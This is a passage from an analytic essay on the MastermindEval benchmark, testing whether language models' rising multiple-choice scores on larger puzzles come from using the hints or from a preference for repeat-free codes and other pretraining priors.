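The matching averages don't prove that the models use the hints. The formula for A(p) describes any solver that keeps the right code, rejects some of the distractors and guesses among the rest. The average score would be the same whether the solver rejected distractors for repeating a colour or for contradicting a hint, as long as the same number remained.

To match the models' mean scores with random distractors, a solver of this kind would have to leave 82% of distractors uneliminated at (2, 4), 53% at (3, 5) and 31% at (4, 6). The shares of repeat-free codes are 75%, 48% and 28%. Golde and colleagues could reply that their "well-informed eliminations" also reject more distractors as the puzzles grow. The hint-blind rule still has an advantage because it predicts what share of distractors should survive at each size, while their explanation gives no numbers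 and would fit any rise in scores.

On the other hand, the rule was devised after the scores were known, and anyone who looks through enough features of a dataset may find one that follows a given curve. A coincidence is less likely here because the rule has no number that could be adjusted to improve the fit, and it matches six averages, including the reversal between random and close distractors. But the six averages are not independent evidence, because the same eight models produced all of them.

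An average can also hide large differences between models. The next table shows how many percentage points each model scored above or below the rule at (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 6), in that order.

| Model | Random distractors | Close distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B | −11, −5, −6 | −12, −3, −1 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −2, 0, +4 | +2, +3, +3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −10, −8, −10 | −9, −3, −1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −3, −6, −6 | 0, 0, +2 |
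| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | +5, +4, +6 | +3, +5, +7 |
| Phi-4 14B | +11, +2, +1 | +14, +6, +7 |
| Qwen-2.5 (R1) 1.5B | −3, −3, −1 | 0, −2, +4 |
| Qwen-2.5 (R1) 7B | −7, −9, −17 | −8, −7, −13 |

Two models score within five points of the rule throughout. One is Qwen-2.5 (R1) 1.5B, so the rule would explain nearly all of that model's ability to choose codes it could not write.

Phi-4 must be doing more than following the rule in the smallest puzzles, where it beats the rule by 11 and 14 points. It also wrote the right code in half of those puzzles, so it can evidently make some use of the hints when there are few of them. With random distractors, its lead over the rule almost disappears by (4, 6), where it wrote only 3% of the codes correctly. We would expect this from a model that does some real deduction in small puzzles and prefers codes without repeats at every size. With close distractors, however,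 it still leads by 7 points at (4, 6), which the rule doesn't explain.

Qwen-2.5 (R1) 7B is the clearest exception among models that score below the rule. It falls further behind the rule with random distractors as the puzzles grow, and is 17 points lower at (4, 6). If it prefers repeat-free codes, the preference is too weak to decide many of its choices, or another feature of the options outweighs it. Its scores still rise from 0.26 to 0.49, as they would with a weak preference.

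The rule also can't explain why Qwen-2.5 3B and Llama-3.2 3B scored below 25% on the smallest puzzles with random distractors, because it never scores that low. A solver with the opposite preference, who chose an option with a repeated colour whenever there was one, would score only 11% on these puzzles. The two models may therefore lean slightly towards codes like "purple, purple" when a code is only two colours long, and towards codes without repeats when it is longer.

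The hints may still play some part in the rise, because the averages show only that it could happen without them. A more direct test would be to split the models' existing answers by the number of repeat-free options. A model that follows the rule should drop to about 25% when all four options are repeat-free.

### If the prompt listed the options

The close distractors have a second, much worse weakness. Each differs from the right code in one position, but two distractors usually differ from each other in two. A solver who sees all four options can therefore ignore the hints and pick the option that differs from each of the others in only one position. With "orange, orange", "orange, black", "orange, brown" and "brown, black", that option is "orange, black".

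This method fails only when all three distractors change the same position, as in "purple, purple", "purple, orange", "purple, green" and "purple, blue". Then every option is one colour away from every other. The number of ways to choose three close distractors that change the same position, divided by the number of ways to choose any three, is

$$q=\frac{c\binom{n-1}{3}}{\binom{c(n-1)}{3}},$$

which comes to 10% at (2, 4), 5% at (3, 5) and 4% at (4, 6). The solver guesses in those cases and is right otherwise, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.75q, or about 93%, 96% and 97%. Of the 100 published (2, 4) puzzles in the count, 12 have all their distractors in the same position, and the method would score 91% on the whole sample.

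This method's scores also rise with size, but they are so high that the eight models, which averaged 34% at (2, 4), clearly weren't using it. The published puzzle text suggests that the models never saw the options together, which would explain why.

How an evaluator sets up the test could change this. Golde and colleagues refer anyone who wants to run the multiple-choice puzzles to the LM Evaluation Harness. According to the harness's *Concepts & Architecture*, a task file has one field for the prompt and another for the list of answer options. An evaluator could still copy the options into the prompt, and would have to do so to test a closed model that doesn't reveal its token probabilities. A strong model could then solve most of the puzzles that have close distractors by comparing the options.

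Length normalisation should remove little of the advantage of repeat-free codes, because codes with repeated colours are the same length on average.

### What the rule predicts for other sizes

If the correct codes never repeat a colour, the rule makes predictions for any code length and number of colours. The table lists the sizes in order of the number of possible codes, including (2, 6), (4, 4) and the two larger sizes that flair has since published.

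| Size (c, n) | Possible codes | Codes without a repeat | Rule, random distractors | Rule, close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 16 | 75% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| (2, 6) | 36 | 83% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| (3, 5) | 125 | 48% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| (4, 4) | 256 | 9% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| (4, 6) | 1,296 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| (5, 7) | 16,807 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (6, 8) | 262,144 | 8% | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The rule's score does not always rise with the number of codes. Adding colours while keeping the length the same makes repeats rarer and lowers the score, so the rule does worse at (2, 6) than at (2, 4), even though (2, 6) has more than twice as many codes. Making the code longer makes repeats more common and raises the score. At (4, 4), the right code uses every available colour, so changing any one of them creates a repeat, and the rule always finds the answer among close distractors.

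The benchmark's puzzles have two more colours than positions, and at these sizes the effect of length is larger. The share of close codes without a repeat is 2/(c + 1), which shrinks towards zero as the code gets longer, and the share of random codes without a repeat shrinks much faster. The rule would therefore eventually score close to 100% with either kind of distractor, even though the puzzles would be far too large for it to have any chance of writing the answer.

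The predictions for (5, 7) and (6, 8) apply only if flair built the new puzzles the same way as the old ones, and there is some reason to doubt this. The program seems to have opened at least some of the larger puzzles with a guess that used only two colours, while none of the opening guesses counted at the smaller sizes repeated a colour. So the program has probably changed, and the way it draws the secret codes may have changed too.

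The secret code in one (5, 7) puzzle from *mastermind 57 prompt* is "purple, black, pink, blue, orange", which has no repeat. Only 15% of all codes at that size are repeat-free, which suggests that the program still chooses secret codes without repeats, but one code isn't enough to settle it. If the program now draws both right codes and random distractors from all possible codes, the lack of repeats no longer identifies the right code, and the rule's score drops to 25%. Models that had relied on repeat-free codes would then lose most of their advantage at (5, 7) and (6, 8), while models that had been using the hints would keep theirs.

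## Can a little use of the hints go further in bigger puzzles?

A little use of the hints can go further in bigger puzzles, but probably not far enough to explain most of the rise in scores. In a bigger puzzle, each wrong option contradicts more of the hints, so a solver has more chances to catch it. A model that used the hints weakly would therefore score higher as the puzzles grew, even if it used them no better. This could account for about a quarter of the average rise with random distractors and a little under half with close ones. Small advantages could also add up over a longer code, but that effect is much too weak to explain the rise. Golde and colleagues tested neither idea, and these estimates come from applying simple rules to their published puzzles and scores.

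### Counting shared colours

One puzzle of size (4, 6) uses the colours pink, purple, yellow, blue, orange and red. The last guess is "pink, purple, red, blue", and the hint is that all four colours are in the code but in the wrong position. The options share different numbers of colours with that guess:

| Option | Colours shared with "pink, purple, red, blue" |
|---|---|
| purple, pink, blue, red | 4 |
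| pink, purple, yellow, blue | 3 |
| yellow, purple, orange, red | 2 |
| red, purple, orange, purple | 2 |

Only "purple, pink, blue, red" can be right. A solver can see this from one hint by counting alone, without thinking about positions, and the same is true for two of the other three hints. Counting helps much less when the solver has to write the code, because the four colours can be arranged in 24 orders.

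Counting colours is a form of partial elimination, which means rejecting options using only some of the information in the hints. It never rejects the right code, but it can let wrong ones through. Golde and colleagues suggest "well-informed eliminations", and counting colours is one form these could take.

Counting colours is often enough to find the answer. In 14 of 16 puzzles from *mastermind 46*, which have random distractors, comparing the options' colours with every hint leaves only the right one. In one of the two exceptions, "orange, pink, yellow, red" and "pink, yellow, red, orange" both survive because they contain the same colours. The guess "yellow, pink, yellow, red" has three colours in the correct position, so checking positions against that one hint rules out the second option. In the other exception, the wrong option "orange, red, blue, orange" also fits every colour count.

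A solver who counted colours perfectly and guessed among the remaining options would score 94% on these puzzles and 90% on 40 published (2, 4) puzzles with close distractors. The eight models averaged 62% and 34% under those conditions, so they weren't counting perfectly. A perfect counter would also have little room to improve as the puzzles grow, so if partial elimination causes the rise in scores, the models must be doing it badly.

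### Using only the first hint

A solver might count colours correctly but read only the first hint. In the (4, 6) puzzles, the first guess has four different colours. Of the 1,296 possible codes, 16 contain none of those colours, 260 contain one, 660 contain two, 336 contain three and 24 contain all four. About 26% of random wrong codes therefore fit a first hint of three shared colours, and fewer than 2% fit a hint of four.

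The right code always shares at least two colours with the first guess, because it has no repeats and only two colours are missing from that guess. Averaged over all possible right codes, 34% of random distractors fit the first hint's colour count, compared with 51% at (2, 4) and 40% at (3, 5).

| Size (c, n) | Random distractors that fit the first hint's colour count | Solver's accuracy, random distractors | Solver's accuracy, close distractors |
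|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 51% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| (3, 5) | 40% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| (4, 6) | 34% | 0.61 | 0.56 |

This solver's accuracy rises with both kinds of distractor, although it does the same thing at every size. At (4, 6) it scores almost the same as the eight models' average. But at (2, 4) it gets nearly half the puzzles right, while the models got only about a third, so their scores rose much more steeply.

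This method also works against close distractors, which share all but one colour with the right code, because changing a single colour can change the colour count. In the puzzle above, replacing any one colour of "purple, pink, blue, red" leaves at most three colours in common with the last guess, so the hint for that guess excludes all 20 possible close distractors.

### Noticing some of the contradictions

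A model that used the hints weakly might process all of them but miss most contradictions, so the number of hints each distractor contradicts would matter. The next table gives averages for the 40 puzzles of size (2, 4) and the 16 of size (4, 6), counting only contradictions that show up in the colours.

| Size (c, n) | Hints per puzzle | Hints contradicted by a random distractor | Hints contradicted by a close distractor |
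|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| (4, 6) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Most of the increase comes from the bigger puzzles simply having more hints. Random distractors also contradict a larger share of them.

Suppose that a model notices each contradiction with probability q and rejects the option whenever it notices one. A distractor that contradicts h hints then survives with probability

$$(1-q)^h.$$

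If q is 0.2, a distractor that contradicts one hint survives 80% of the time and one that contradicts three survives 51% of the time, even though the model's skill is the same in both cases.

The scores at (2, 4) show how large q would have to be, and the same q then gives a prediction for (4, 6):

| | Score at (2, 4) | Contradictions noticed (q) | Predicted score at (4, 6) | Actual score at (4, 6) |
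|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of eight models, random distractors | 0.31 | 17% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Mean of eight models, close distractors | 0.34 | 22% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, random distractors | 0.44 | 44% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4, close distractors | 0.49 | 48% | 0.68 | 0.61 |

If skill stayed constant, the average model's score would rise by 8 points with random distractors and 9 points with close ones. The actual rises were 31 and 21 points. To reach the actual scores at (4, 6), the models would have to notice more than a third of the contradictions with either kind of distractor. It's hard to see why they would get so much better at this in puzzles where they almost never wrote the answer.

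Some contradictions may be easier to detect in bigger puzzles, because a random distractor can be wrong about two or three colours at once. But a close distractor changes only one colour, so it can alter a colour count by at most one and never produces these larger mismatches. With close distractors, the models would still have to detect about 35% of contradictions at (4, 6), up from 22% at (2, 4).

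The predictions are rough because the (4, 6) figures rest on only 16 puzzles, and the calculation leaves out contradictions about position and assumes that models detect each contradiction independently. Still, an error of a few points wouldn't close the 23-point gap with random distractors.

For Phi-4, by contrast, constant skill accounts for the whole rise in score with random distractors and predicts a larger rise than the model achieved with close ones. Phi-4 also wrote half of the smallest codes correctly, so partial elimination is a plausible explanation for this model, although a preference for codes without repeats could also have contributed.

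This explanation doesn't work for the models that started at or below chance. Qwen-2.5 3B scored 22% with random distractors at (2, 4) and 23% with close ones. A solver who sometimes rejects wrong options and never rejects the right one can't score below 25%, so the hints evidently gave this model no net help in the small puzzles. If they had still given no net help in the bigger puzzles, its scores would have stayed near 25%, but they rose to 60% and 53%. Llama-3.2 3B shows nearly the same pattern.

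### Adding up small advantages

The accumulation explanation is that these models may never reject an option outright, but the hints may still make each colour of the right code slightly more probable. Log-likelihood scoring adds up the log-probabilities of all the colours, so a longer code would give the right option more of these small advantages.

Suppose that each colour of the right code scores higher than a colour of a wrong code by d on average, and that each colour's score varies randomly with standard deviation s. Over c colours, the average advantage grows to cd. If the variations are independent, the standard deviation grows only to s√c, because some of them cancel out. The separation between right and wrong options, measured in standard deviations, is

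$$d'=\frac{cd}{s\sqrt{c}}=\frac{d\sqrt{c}}{s}.$$

Going from two colours to four doubles the advantage and multiplies the noise by 1.41, so the separation also grows by a factor of 1.41.

To find out whether this is enough, we need to convert accuracy into separation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, has a standard method for this. As *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* describes it, each option produces an internal response, and the person chooses the option with the largest one. Log-likelihood scoring follows the same rule, with the option's total score as the response. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the accuracy with four options is

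$$P=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx.$$

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a wrong option scores below x. The first factor describes how likely the right option is to score x, and the cube is the chance that all three wrong options score below x. A separation of 0 gives 25%.

The number of options matters a great deal. In an example from *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, the same signal gives an accuracy of 0.74 with two options, 0.64 with three and 0.58 with four. Researchers have long used tables for the conversion, and Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, corrected errors in the standard ones. Solving the formula numerically for the models' mean scores gives these separations:

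| | Accuracy at (2, 4) | Separation | Accuracy at (4, 6) | Separation | Growth in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractors | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 5.5 times |
| Close distractors | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 3.1 times |

Accumulation predicts that separation will grow by a factor of 1.41. With random distractors, separation would rise from 0.22 to 0.31 and accuracy from 0.31 to 0.34, a gain of 3 points instead of 31. Because separation grows only with the square root of the code's length, a code would need about 60 colours to reach the separation that the models showed with four.

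Close distractors are an even bigger problem for this explanation. If the colours' scores are independent, the colours that a close distractor shares with the right code add the same amount to both totals and cancel out. Only the one colour that differs can separate the totals, so the separation shouldn't grow with the length of the code, but accuracy rose by 21 points.

The models that started below chance provide another test. Qwen-2.5 3B scored 22%, which corresponds to a separation of about −0.12, so it slightly favoured wrong codes. Adding up more of this bias would lower its accuracy to about 21% at (4, 6), but it scored 60% there.

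The independence assumptions are unrealistic. A model computes each colour's probability from the colours before it, so changing the first colour of a code also changes the scores of the later ones. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* notes that the conversion assumes the four options' responses are independent, but options that share colours tend to have similar scores. These dependencies could distort the exact separations, but they are unlikely to turn a predicted gain of 3 points into one of 31, and they don't explain why a bias against the right code would reverse.

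The advantage per colour could be larger in bigger puzzles. With random distractors, it would have to be nearly four times as large relative to the noise at (4, 6) as at (2, 4) to explain the rise. But then the rise would come mainly from whatever made each colour more informative, and the length of the code would matter little.

### Is partial elimination a confound?

Of these two explanations, only partial elimination could matter much, and it is real deduction. A solver who rejects "yellow, purple, orange, red" because the code must contain pink and blue has drawn a valid conclusion from a hint. Different hints would change this solver's choice, but not the hint-blind rule's.

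It is also a confound if we take rising scores as a sign that models reason better about bigger puzzles. The first-hint solver improves from 49% to 61% with random distractors because its one simple check excludes more options in bigger puzzles, but it can't combine hints at any size. A rising score can therefore partly reflect real use of the hints without showing that models get better at using them as complexity increases.

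The two ways of rejecting options are hard to separate because they often give the same result. If a hint shows that all the colours of a repeat-free guess are in the code, the code has no repeats. About 40 of 100 published (4, 6) puzzles contain such a hint, compared with 9 of the 40 examined at (2, 4). In these puzzles, a model that rejects "red, purple, orange, purple" could be drawing the right conclusion from the hint, or it could be biased against repeated colours. It could also be favouring the other options because it tends to copy colours it has just read.

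Puzzles where no option repeats a colour would be more informative, because a model that eliminates options by counting should still do well on them.

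## What does pretraining teach a model to prefer, and when does that raise its score?

Pretraining teaches a model to expect common words, words that suit the topic, words it has just read, and familiar kinds of list. Such an expectation raises a multiple-choice score only if right answers fit it more often than wrong ones do. In Mastermind, whether they do can change with the size of the puzzles, even when the model stays the same. Golde and colleagues credit "statistical regularities from pretraining" for the rise in scores but don't name any, so their explanation is hard to test until we specify regularities we can measure.

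### Common words

The simplest regularity is how common a word is. A slightly more complex one is how often the word follows the few words before it. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how far these two frequencies and topic account for a model's predictions. They took words from sentences outside the models' training data and recorded the probability each model gave each word. Then they counted how often the word occurred in the training data, alone and at the end of sequences of up to five words. To measure topic, they compared each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the average embedding of its context.

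Together, the three measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues tested models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using more than 1,400 versions saved at different points in training. Early in training, the predictions followed the frequencies of single words, and later they followed those of longer sequences. The 98% figure applies to ordinary sentences, where most words in the dictionary would be absurd. Four Mastermind codes are much harder to tell apart with these measures, because all of them consist of colours.

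A model that went by frequency alone would favour codes full of common colour words, perhaps "black" and "white" over "purple". This would actually lower its score. In the published puzzles, the right code doesn't repeat a colour, so it can contain the most common colour only once, while a random distractor can be "black, black, white, black". The distractors' totals therefore vary more, and the highest total is more likely to belong to one of them. If the totals roughly follow bell curves, the accuracy with three random distractors is

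$$P=\frac18+\frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\frac{r^2}{1+r^2},\qquad r^2=\frac{n-c}{n-1},$$

where r² is the variance of the right code's total divided by that of a random code's total. The formula gives 22% at (2, 4), 21% at (3, 5) and 19% at (4, 6). Qwen-2.5 3B and Llama-3.2 3B scored 22% and 23% on the smallest puzzles, so a liking for common colours may have pulled them below chance. It can't explain why they reached 60% and 56% on the largest ones.

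### Words that suit the topic

A word can also be probable because it fits the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues tested whether this can outweigh the impossibility of what a sentence describes. They gave 35 models with no training beyond pretraining pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which makes one sentence possible and the other impossible. A model is scored as right if it assigns the possible sentence a higher probability.

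The models usually got it right when the possible sentence was also the typical one, such as a doctor rather than a stamp discovering a cure. But when the possible word was off-topic and the impossible word was on-topic, every model scored at or below chance. In one of these pairs, the odd but possible sentence has an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the impossible sentence has a brake giving the ticket. The models tended to prefer sentences like the one with the brake.

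The tests used 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and the pattern was the same in both languages. No Pythia model, from the smallest at 14 million parameters to the largest at 12 billion, rose above chance on the hardest English pairs at any point in training. The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living being can do. Still, it is good evidence that a model can favor a word that the rest of the sentence rules out.

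All the colours in a Mastermind puzzle fit the topic equally well, but the guesses mention some more often than others, and a hint can exclude the colours it mentions. If the guess "brown, pink" gets no hits, neither colour is in the code, yet the hint adds another mention of each to the prompt. A model that relies on association would assign brown and pink a higher probability, when it should rule them out.

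### Copying from the prompt

Models also learn to repeat what a text already contains. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared models from Meta's OPT family with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They replaced some or all of the tokens in ordinary texts with random ones. Larger models assigned the resulting texts higher probability, even when every token was random, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They attribute this to copying, since larger models are better at following the preceding text.

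They saw something similar in 74 multiple-choice tasks, where larger models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong options. To improve a score, the probability of the right code therefore has to rise more than the probabilities of the distractors.

Copying could raise a model's score in Mastermind even if the model ignored the feedback. Suppose that a model picks the option that shares the most colours with the first guess, and chooses at random between tied options. Its score depends on how it counts repeated colours. If the first guess is "pink, purple, red, blue", the code "pink, pink, pink, purple" contains only two of the guess's colours. But all four of its positions hold a colour from the guess, so a model that counted positions would find four matches, the maximum. The next table shows the score that each way of counting would produce, assuming that neither the right code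 nor the first guess repeats a colour, as in the published puzzles.

| Size (c, n) | Counting each colour once, random distractors | Counting each colour once, close distractors | Counting every position, random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| (3, 5) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| (4, 6) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

A model that counted each colour once would gain 17 points with random distractors and 10 with close ones, about half of what the eight models gained on average. It would gain because a code without repeats contains more distinct colours, which gives it more chances to match the guess. A model that counted every position would stay below chance at every size. Copying could therefore produce a good part of the rise or none of it, depending on whether a model that has just used a colour predicts that colour again.

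### Do models expect lists without repeats?

Nobody seems to have measured this for colour codes, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance on Random Number Generation Tasks*, Harrison (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 for random sequences of numbers and found that it repeated numbers notably less often than people do. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reviews research that found people switch between outcomes too often and avoid long runs when they try to be random. A model could pick up this habit from human text, and a prompt about a secret code might bring it out.

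The instructions for playing whole games may encourage it further. They allow duplicates, but their only example guess, "green, yellow, black, blue", has none.

On the other hand, text about Mastermind contains plenty of codes with repeats. Knuth's recommended opening is 1122, and the answer to the puzzle in his article is 3632. The later guesses in a MastermindEval prompt also sometimes repeat a colour, and a model that copies patterns might therefore favour answers with repeats. Harrison's result is a weak guide to the eight models, because it comes from an older chatbot that wrote numbers freely, while the eight models scored fixed lists of colours. It is plausible that these models prefer repeat-free codes, but this is still a guess.

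### Preferences in problems with one right answer

The hints in a Mastermind puzzle leave only one possible code, so in principle a preference shouldn't matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, explain why it can matter anyway. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{problem})\ \propto\ P(\text{problem}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer}).$$

The last factor is the prior preference, and the one before it expresses how well the problem fits the answer. In Mastermind, that fit should be 1 for a code that would have produced exactly the feedback shown and 0 for any other code. Those values rule out every code except the right one, however improbable it was to begin with. But if a model reads the hints unreliably, it gives several codes a value above 0, and the prior preference helps determine which one it chooses.

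McCoy and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, using tasks that a simple procedure can solve. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the procedure is the same in both cases. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Its accuracy at swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it was 83% for probable answers and 2% for improbable ones.

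A model's mistakes show its preference for probable text, and this preference affects its answer more when it can work out less from the problem. McCoy and colleagues encoded a sentence that said people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In a set of such sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more ordinary wording more often than the right one. With a rarer cipher that GPT-4 could hardly decode, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

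Training for reasoning weakens the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tasks with a preview of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable ones, and it used more tokens when the answer was improbable. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be much smaller in the strongest systems of 2026. But the eight models in the Mastermind test date from the same period as o1 or shortly after, and most are far smaller than those McCoy and colleagues tested.

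The eight models also had to answer without working anything out in writing. Judging by how rarely they could write the code, they got less out of the hints as the puzzles grew. Their prior preferences should therefore have influenced their answers more on the bigger puzzles, though that alone doesn't raise or lower a score.

### A preference has to agree with the answer key

Suppose that a model follows some preference in a share λ of the puzzles and guesses among the four options in the rest. If A is the accuracy it would have by always following the preference, its actual accuracy is

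$$\frac14+\lambda\Big(A-\frac14\Big).$$

The gain over chance is the strength of the preference, λ, multiplied by how well the preference agrees with the answer key, A − ¼. The strength depends on the model, while the agreement depends on which right and wrong answers the test contains, so puzzle size can change the agreement without changing the model.

For example, take an invented model that likes codes containing pink and follows this preference half the time. Say that always following it would score 30% in small puzzles and 70% in big ones, because of the way someone built them:

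$$\text{small puzzles: } 0.25+0.5\times(0.30-0.25)=0.275$$

$$\text{big puzzles: } 0.25+0.5\times(0.70-0.25)=0.475$$

The score rises by 20 points, although the model prefers pink as strongly as before and has learned nothing about Mastermind. If A were below 25%, the same preference would lower the score, and a stronger one would lower it further.

A preference for repeat-free codes fits this pattern, because a model that always followed it would score 33%, 48% and 66% at the three sizes with random distractors. With λ fixed at 0.86, chosen to match the middle size, the formula gives 32%, 45% and 60%, and the eight models averaged 31%, 45% and 62%. With close distractors, the same λ gives 34%, 43% and 50%, and the models averaged 34%, 45% and 55%. So one preference of constant strength reproduces most of the average rise, though the hints may explain some of the five-point shortfall at (4,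 6) with close distractors. It doesn't fit every model. Qwen-2.5 3B would need a negative λ for the smallest puzzles, meaning that it preferred codes with repeats there.

### When the wrong answers become more famous

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, deliberately varied how well a model's preference agreed with the answer key. They kept the right answers to 12,210 factual questions and replaced the wrong ones with either more famous or less famous names, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. Fame is a reasonable stand-in for a prior preference, because the models tended to assign higher probability to more famous names when no question was present (average rank correlation 0.70).

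The table shows how accurately four of the 22 tested open models answered questions that require combining several facts. The second column gives the correlation between the fame of the chosen answer and whether that answer was right, averaged across all 22 models.

| Wrong answers | Correlation of fame with being right | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
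| Chosen at random | −0.23 | 44.9% | 41.0% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| All more famous than the right one | −0.86 | 45.5% | 42.0% | 33.6% | 31.1% |
| All less famous than the right one | +0.20 | 44.9% | 41.8% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

Much of the swing from −0.86 to +0.20 follows from how Abdallah and colleagues built the questions, so it is weaker evidence that models favour famous answers than they suggest. If every wrong answer is more famous than the right one, even a model that guesses will pick a more famous answer whenever it makes a mistake. The same problem affects their finding that when models got a question right without options but wrong with them, they chose a more famous answer 99.8% of the time.

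Accuracy is better evidence, and it hardly changed for these four models. Gemma-2-9B even improved when the wrong answers became more famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names often had little to do with the question, which made them easier to reject. If so, changing the wrong answers altered both how attractive they were and how well they suited the topic, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Something similar can happen when Mastermind puzzles get larger and their distractors change too.

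Accuracy changed more clearly in larger commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong answers, 58.7% when they were all more famous than the right one and 67.3% when they were all less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6% in the same three conditions. A preference for famous names evidently still affected capable models' scores, but only by a few points.

The effect was much larger when Abdallah and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the above". DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 68.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 41.0% to 3.2%. The questions were the same, so greater knowledge can't explain a gain as large as DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. It probably favored the phrase "None of the above", while Qwen2.5-7B avoided it. Because the phrase was always the right answer, favoring it raised a model's score.

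Their method for correcting the bias towards fame may work partly for the same reason. It lowers the probabilities of famous options by an amount learned from a small set of questions with known answers. On questions where every wrong answer was more famous than the right one, it raised Falcon-7B's accuracy from 26.5% to 76.2%. But always picking the least famous option would have scored 100% on those questions. Falcon-7B started out barely above chance, so a large part of its improvement probably came from acquiring a preference that matched the answer key, and less from uncovering knowledge that the bias had masked.

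### Does pretraining also teach procedures?

A model may learn more than surface preferences from pretraining. Golde and colleagues also mention "implicit knowledge", which could include some general method of eliminating possibilities. The best evidence that pretraining teaches methods comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). They wanted to know which documents influence a model's answers. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

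They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 questions in simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of the line between two points. If a model merely looked up its answers, documents containing the answer should have been among the most influential. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but for only 7.4% and 0% of the mathematical questions.

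Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence other slope problems with different numbers. Many of these documents explained the method in a formula or in computer code. At least one of those explanations was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues also tried questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and mostly found no such link, which makes it less likely that similar wording explains the result.

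Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample of 5 million pretraining documents, but consider this unlikely. They also accept that reasoning can be brittle and depend on pretraining statistics.

Later work supports the idea that procedures can carry over from pretraining. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), models trained on sequences generated by explicit algorithms before learning algorithmic tasks. Which abilities improved depended on the kind of sequence. A model that has learned one procedure may therefore gain little on a problem that needs another.

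Neither result applies easily to the Mastermind scores. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that their models solved at least 80% of the time, and the models wrote out the steps. The eight Mastermind models had to choose an answer without writing out any steps, and their scores when they did write them out suggest that any procedure they had learned for combining hints was a poor one.

The two accounts are compatible, because in Bayes' rule a procedure can affect how well the hints fit each code while a preference affects the prior. But they predict different results as puzzles grow. Larger puzzles add steps where a procedure can go wrong, so with a procedure alone, accuracy should fall, or stay flat if the model carries out every step reliably. o3-mini wrote 99% or more of the codes at every size, which suggests a reliable procedure. Partial elimination could still make scores rise,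 but then the model's choices should change when the feedback changes.

If a prior preference is responsible for the higher scores, the model should make much the same choices whatever the feedback, and its accuracy should depend on the mix of options. For example, if the correct codes usually repeated a colour and the distractors didn't, a model with a strong preference for repeat-free codes would score below chance, while a model that had learned to use the feedback would still score above chance.

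## Does a right choice without written steps show reasoning?

A right choice alone doesn't show reasoning, because the model may have worked it out from the hints or picked an option that stood out for another reason. In the (4, 6) puzzles with random distractors, Phi-4 chose the right code 67% of the time but wrote it only 3% of the time. The 67% may overstate what the model can do because the options give away the answer, or the 3% may understate it because writing the answer makes extra demands on the model. Other tests provide evidence for both explanations. Options that give away the answer could also explain why scores rise with puzzle size, if they give away more in bigger puzzles, but the extra demands of writing could not.

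### Answering with the question removed

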